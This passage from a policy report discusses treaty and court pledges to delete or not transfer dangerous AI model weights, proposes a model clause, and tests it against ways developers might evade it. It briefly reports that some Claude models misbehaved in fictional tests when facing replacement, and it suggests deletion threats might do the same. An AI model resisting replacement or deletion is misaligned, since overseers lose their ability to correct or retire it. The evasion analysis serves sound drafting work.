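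Safety researchers would also like to keep dangerous models to study, such as one that deceived its developers. The chemical treaty sets a precedent for this. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a state keep the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The state may hold at most one tonne in total and must normally make them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. A state that receives these chemicals from another member can't pass them on, and both states must give notice 30 days before the transfer.

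The one-tonne limit in the chemical rules has no counterpart here, because a researcher with one copy can make a thousand. Nor can a pledge ignore tiny amounts, as the chemical rules do for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year. The single declared site, the ban on passing material on and the inspections do carry over. Researchers could send code to the site and take away results, with a limit on outgoing data strict enough to block adapters as well as full models. Anything they train from the model would be covered automatically. The case against the exception is that "safety research" describes much of the ordinary work at an AI company, including work that makes models more capable. If the developer runs the site, the exception could in effect let it keep the model.

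A treaty meant to limit dangerous abilities should exempt weights that are already public, because making one company delete a file that anyone can download does nothing to reduce the danger. The exemption must apply only to weights published before a fixed date, preferably one before negotiations began, or a holder could escape the pledge by publishing its weights. Unpublished variants should stay covered. A court that wants to stop a company from benefiting from misused data has less reason to exempt public weights, since the company can keep earning money from a model that others also have.

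People may also depend on derivatives of the covered model. Suppose a hospital group sorts emergency patients with a tool that a supplier fine-tuned from it. Switching the tool off overnight could hurt patients who had no part in the dispute. The supplier could fine-tune another base model in days, but testing the replacement might take months. A court can reasonably allow a year for the change. Two states that fear the model will worry that other users will falsely claim a similar need, and that the exception will continue after the need has ended. They could allow a few serving copies in sealed hardware until a fixed date, with no extension unless both agree.

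The last group is models that a developer has promised to keep. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also thinks, more speculatively, that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic had done more than other laboratories.

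This promise is the opposite of a deletion pledge, and the announcement has no exception for a court order or treaty. The Decoder reports that the company repeated the promise in Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave. In the constitution, Anthropic also accepts that regulation it must comply with can influence its decisions, so a legal duty to delete would presumably prevail. A voluntary deletion pledge to a business partner would be harder to reconcile with the promise.

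Exempting such models automatically would be a mistake, because any developer could then protect a model by announcing that it meant to keep it. But the reasons for keeping them still apply when a regulator objects. If the threat of replacement makes a model misbehave in tests, the threat of deletion might too, so it would be prudent not to let agents that run on the covered model do the deleting. The conflict is also limited, because the promise concerns only models that the company has put to use. Anthropic could keep that promise and still delete most checkpoints, optimizer states and abandoned variants. A pledge not to transfer weights doesn't conflict with the promise.

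Preserving a model doesn't require anyone to run it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes how Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising the same for other models. Anthropic's original commitment aims to avoid irreversibly ruling out future options, and a copy that nobody can use for now would partly achieve that.

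### Sealed custody instead of deletion

In sealed custody, the holder destroys every working copy except one, which it puts beyond its own reach. A random split would do this by turning that copy into two files, one kept by the developer and one by the other party. Each file alone is noise, so the arrangement doesn't depend on a cipher staying unbroken for decades. Both parties must agree to revive the model, and either can permanently prevent its revival by destroying its own file.

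A developer that has promised to preserve the model might dislike that last feature. With secret sharing, any two of three pieces could be enough to restore the model, and a neutral body could hold the third piece. The model would then survive the loss of one piece, but any two custodians could restore it over the third's objection.

Custody has advantages over deletion. Parties can correct a mistake if a court later reverses its decision, and investigators keep a complete reference for testing suspicious files. A government might also be more willing to seal a model that cost $168 million to train than to destroy it. But R is near zero for whoever brings the pieces together. A state can recover a sealed model through an agreement, a theft or a corrupt custodian, without the large training run it would need after deletion. Custody is therefore suitable for a dangerous model only where each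 side trusts the other's continued opposition more than its own ability to find hidden copies, which are a problem under either arrangement.

If researchers must run the sealed model, custody becomes much harder, because the chips need the actual weights. Scher and Thiergart discuss putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Until something like it exists, the pledge should describe a model that people can run as being in monitored use.

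### When a clause reaches every descendant

A definition wide enough to close these gaps can require deleting a whole product line. The leaked miqu model had more than 100 listed descendants within fifteen months. A commercial model might have thousands, most of them belonging to customers. If the developer built its next model by training the covered one further, that model must be deleted too, along with everything built from it. A broad definition also gives the developer a reason to conceal part of a product's ancestry, because disclosing it would lead to the product's destruction.

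The novichok negotiations involved the same choice between narrow and wide definitions. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals with about 300 billion possible members, not counting variants that contain rings of carbon atoms. Russia's version of those two families had seven members. Critics objected that some chemicals in the wide version might not be very toxic, but OPCW members adopted it, together with most of Russia's proposals. The extra breadth did little harm, since the OPCW's scientific advisers had found no commercial use for any of the chemicals they reviewed. A wide definition could do more harm in the case of AI models, because a model's harmless descendants may have paying users.

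Limiting the clause to a set number of generations doesn't help, because a holder can train a model for one step, call the result a child, and repeat until the limit is passed. It is better to cover every descendant at first and release those that pass a test. In a pledge about dangerous abilities, the test can be the comparison with public models described earlier. A court concerned with misused data would instead release any file that contains nothing learned from that data. The release has to be quick, or customers will lose products that were never a threat. The holder should pay for the tests, since it wants to keep the file.

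### A model clause

The following clause is original to this report and is not taken from any treaty, statute or order. It is written for a pledge to delete a dangerous model. To adapt it for a non-transfer pledge, a drafter would remove the second sentence of paragraph 4 and the first sentence of paragraph 7.

1. The covered model is the model that Annex A identifies by name, training dates and file hashes.
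2. A covered artifact is any stored data that contains all or part of the following, or yields it without training when combined with other data, whether the parts are together or separate: (a) the covered model's weights, at any precision; (b) weights from any earlier point in the training that led to the covered model, or from a branch of that training; (c) weights, or changes to weights, computed from those in (a) or (b). Annex B gives examples and does not limit this definition.
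3. Weights that anyone could freely obtain on the date in Annex A are not covered, and no file is covered merely because someone computed it from such weights. Nor is a model covered merely because someone trained it on the covered model's outputs.
4. Within 30 days the holder shall declare every covered artifact, its location, everyone who controls it or a key to it, and everyone who has received a copy. Within 90 days the holder shall delete every covered artifact under its control. It shall not give a covered artifact, or control over one, to anyone, directly or indirectly.
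5. The expert body shall release an artifact if the holder shows that nobody could use it, alone or with other data, to restore the covered model's abilities for less than the share of the original computation in Annex C.
6. If evidence links an undeclared file to the covered model, the file is a covered artifact unless the holder proves otherwise, and paragraph 5 does not apply to it.
7. Only the copies in Annex D may survive, each with a named custodian, place, purpose and end date. Delivery to that custodian does not breach paragraph 4.

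The words "without training" in paragraph 2 keep the clause from covering a training log, because a developer could reproduce the weights from the log only by repeating the run. The clause still covers a chain of stored updates, since anyone can add those up to get the weights. A court order about misused data would need a different version of paragraph 2(b), limited to checkpoints saved after training reached that data.

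### Five attempts to comply on paper only

Suppose the developer of the example model signs this clause but wants to keep the model. It might first delete every 2-terabyte copy and keep the optimizer state, which contains the 32-bit master copy of the weights. Paragraph 2(a) covers the weights at any precision, so it covers the master copy whatever the folder is called.

The developer next keeps ten checkpoints from between 80% and 85% of the run and asks for their release. It argues that finishing the run would take at least 15% of the original computation, and that Annex C sets the limit at 10%. Paragraph 2(b) covers the checkpoints until the experts decide, and the developer has to show that nobody could get the same result with less computation. It probably can't, given the experiments with averaging checkpoints. The outcome of this attempt depends more than any other on the experts being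 competent and independent.

Splitting the weights at random into two files that each look like noise may be a more promising way to evade the clause. The developer keeps one file and sends the other to a sister company. The clause covers both files because together they yield the weights without training, and sending the second breaks paragraph 4. In practice, though, no test can tell either file from ordinary encrypted data, so the other side would have to learn of the split from a document or a witness.

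The developer could also train the model for another 116 days, rename it and present it as new. The EU's guidelines would treat a customer's modification of that size as a new model, but paragraph 2(c) has no such threshold. The developer could obtain a release only by showing that the new model had lost the old abilities and that nobody could cheaply restore them, and it would then have little reason to keep the model.

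The last attempt relies on a partner that lawfully received the base model in January, before the pledge. In April the developer sends the partner a 350-gigabyte file of changed weights and calls it a software update. Changes to weights fall under paragraph 2(c), so the transfer is a breach. But even if the developer sends nothing, the partner still has the base model. Paragraph 4 requires the developer to declare that copy, but the partner never signed the pledge, and the developer can demand the copy's return only if their contract allows it. A state can close this gap by law within its own borders, but elsewhere the partner has to sign the pledge too.

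### What the clause leaves behind

A developer that obeys every paragraph still has its code, its training data and its staff. Its R is 1, so it can train the example model again in 350 days for about $168 million. If efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, the same run two years later would take 39 days and cost about $19 million. The staff also remember which settings and datasets failed, so they can skip many of the trials that preceded the original run. A developer that saved enough of the covered model's answers may also be able to train a substitute on them. Paragraph 3 deliberately excludes that substitute because a rule that extended to outputs would cover much of the internet.

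Parties that want to prevent this can add other duties, such as destroying the filtered training data, not training on saved answers, or keeping new training runs below a limit. Those duties restrict what the developer can do next, and checking them means watching data centres and training runs for as long as the pledge lasts.
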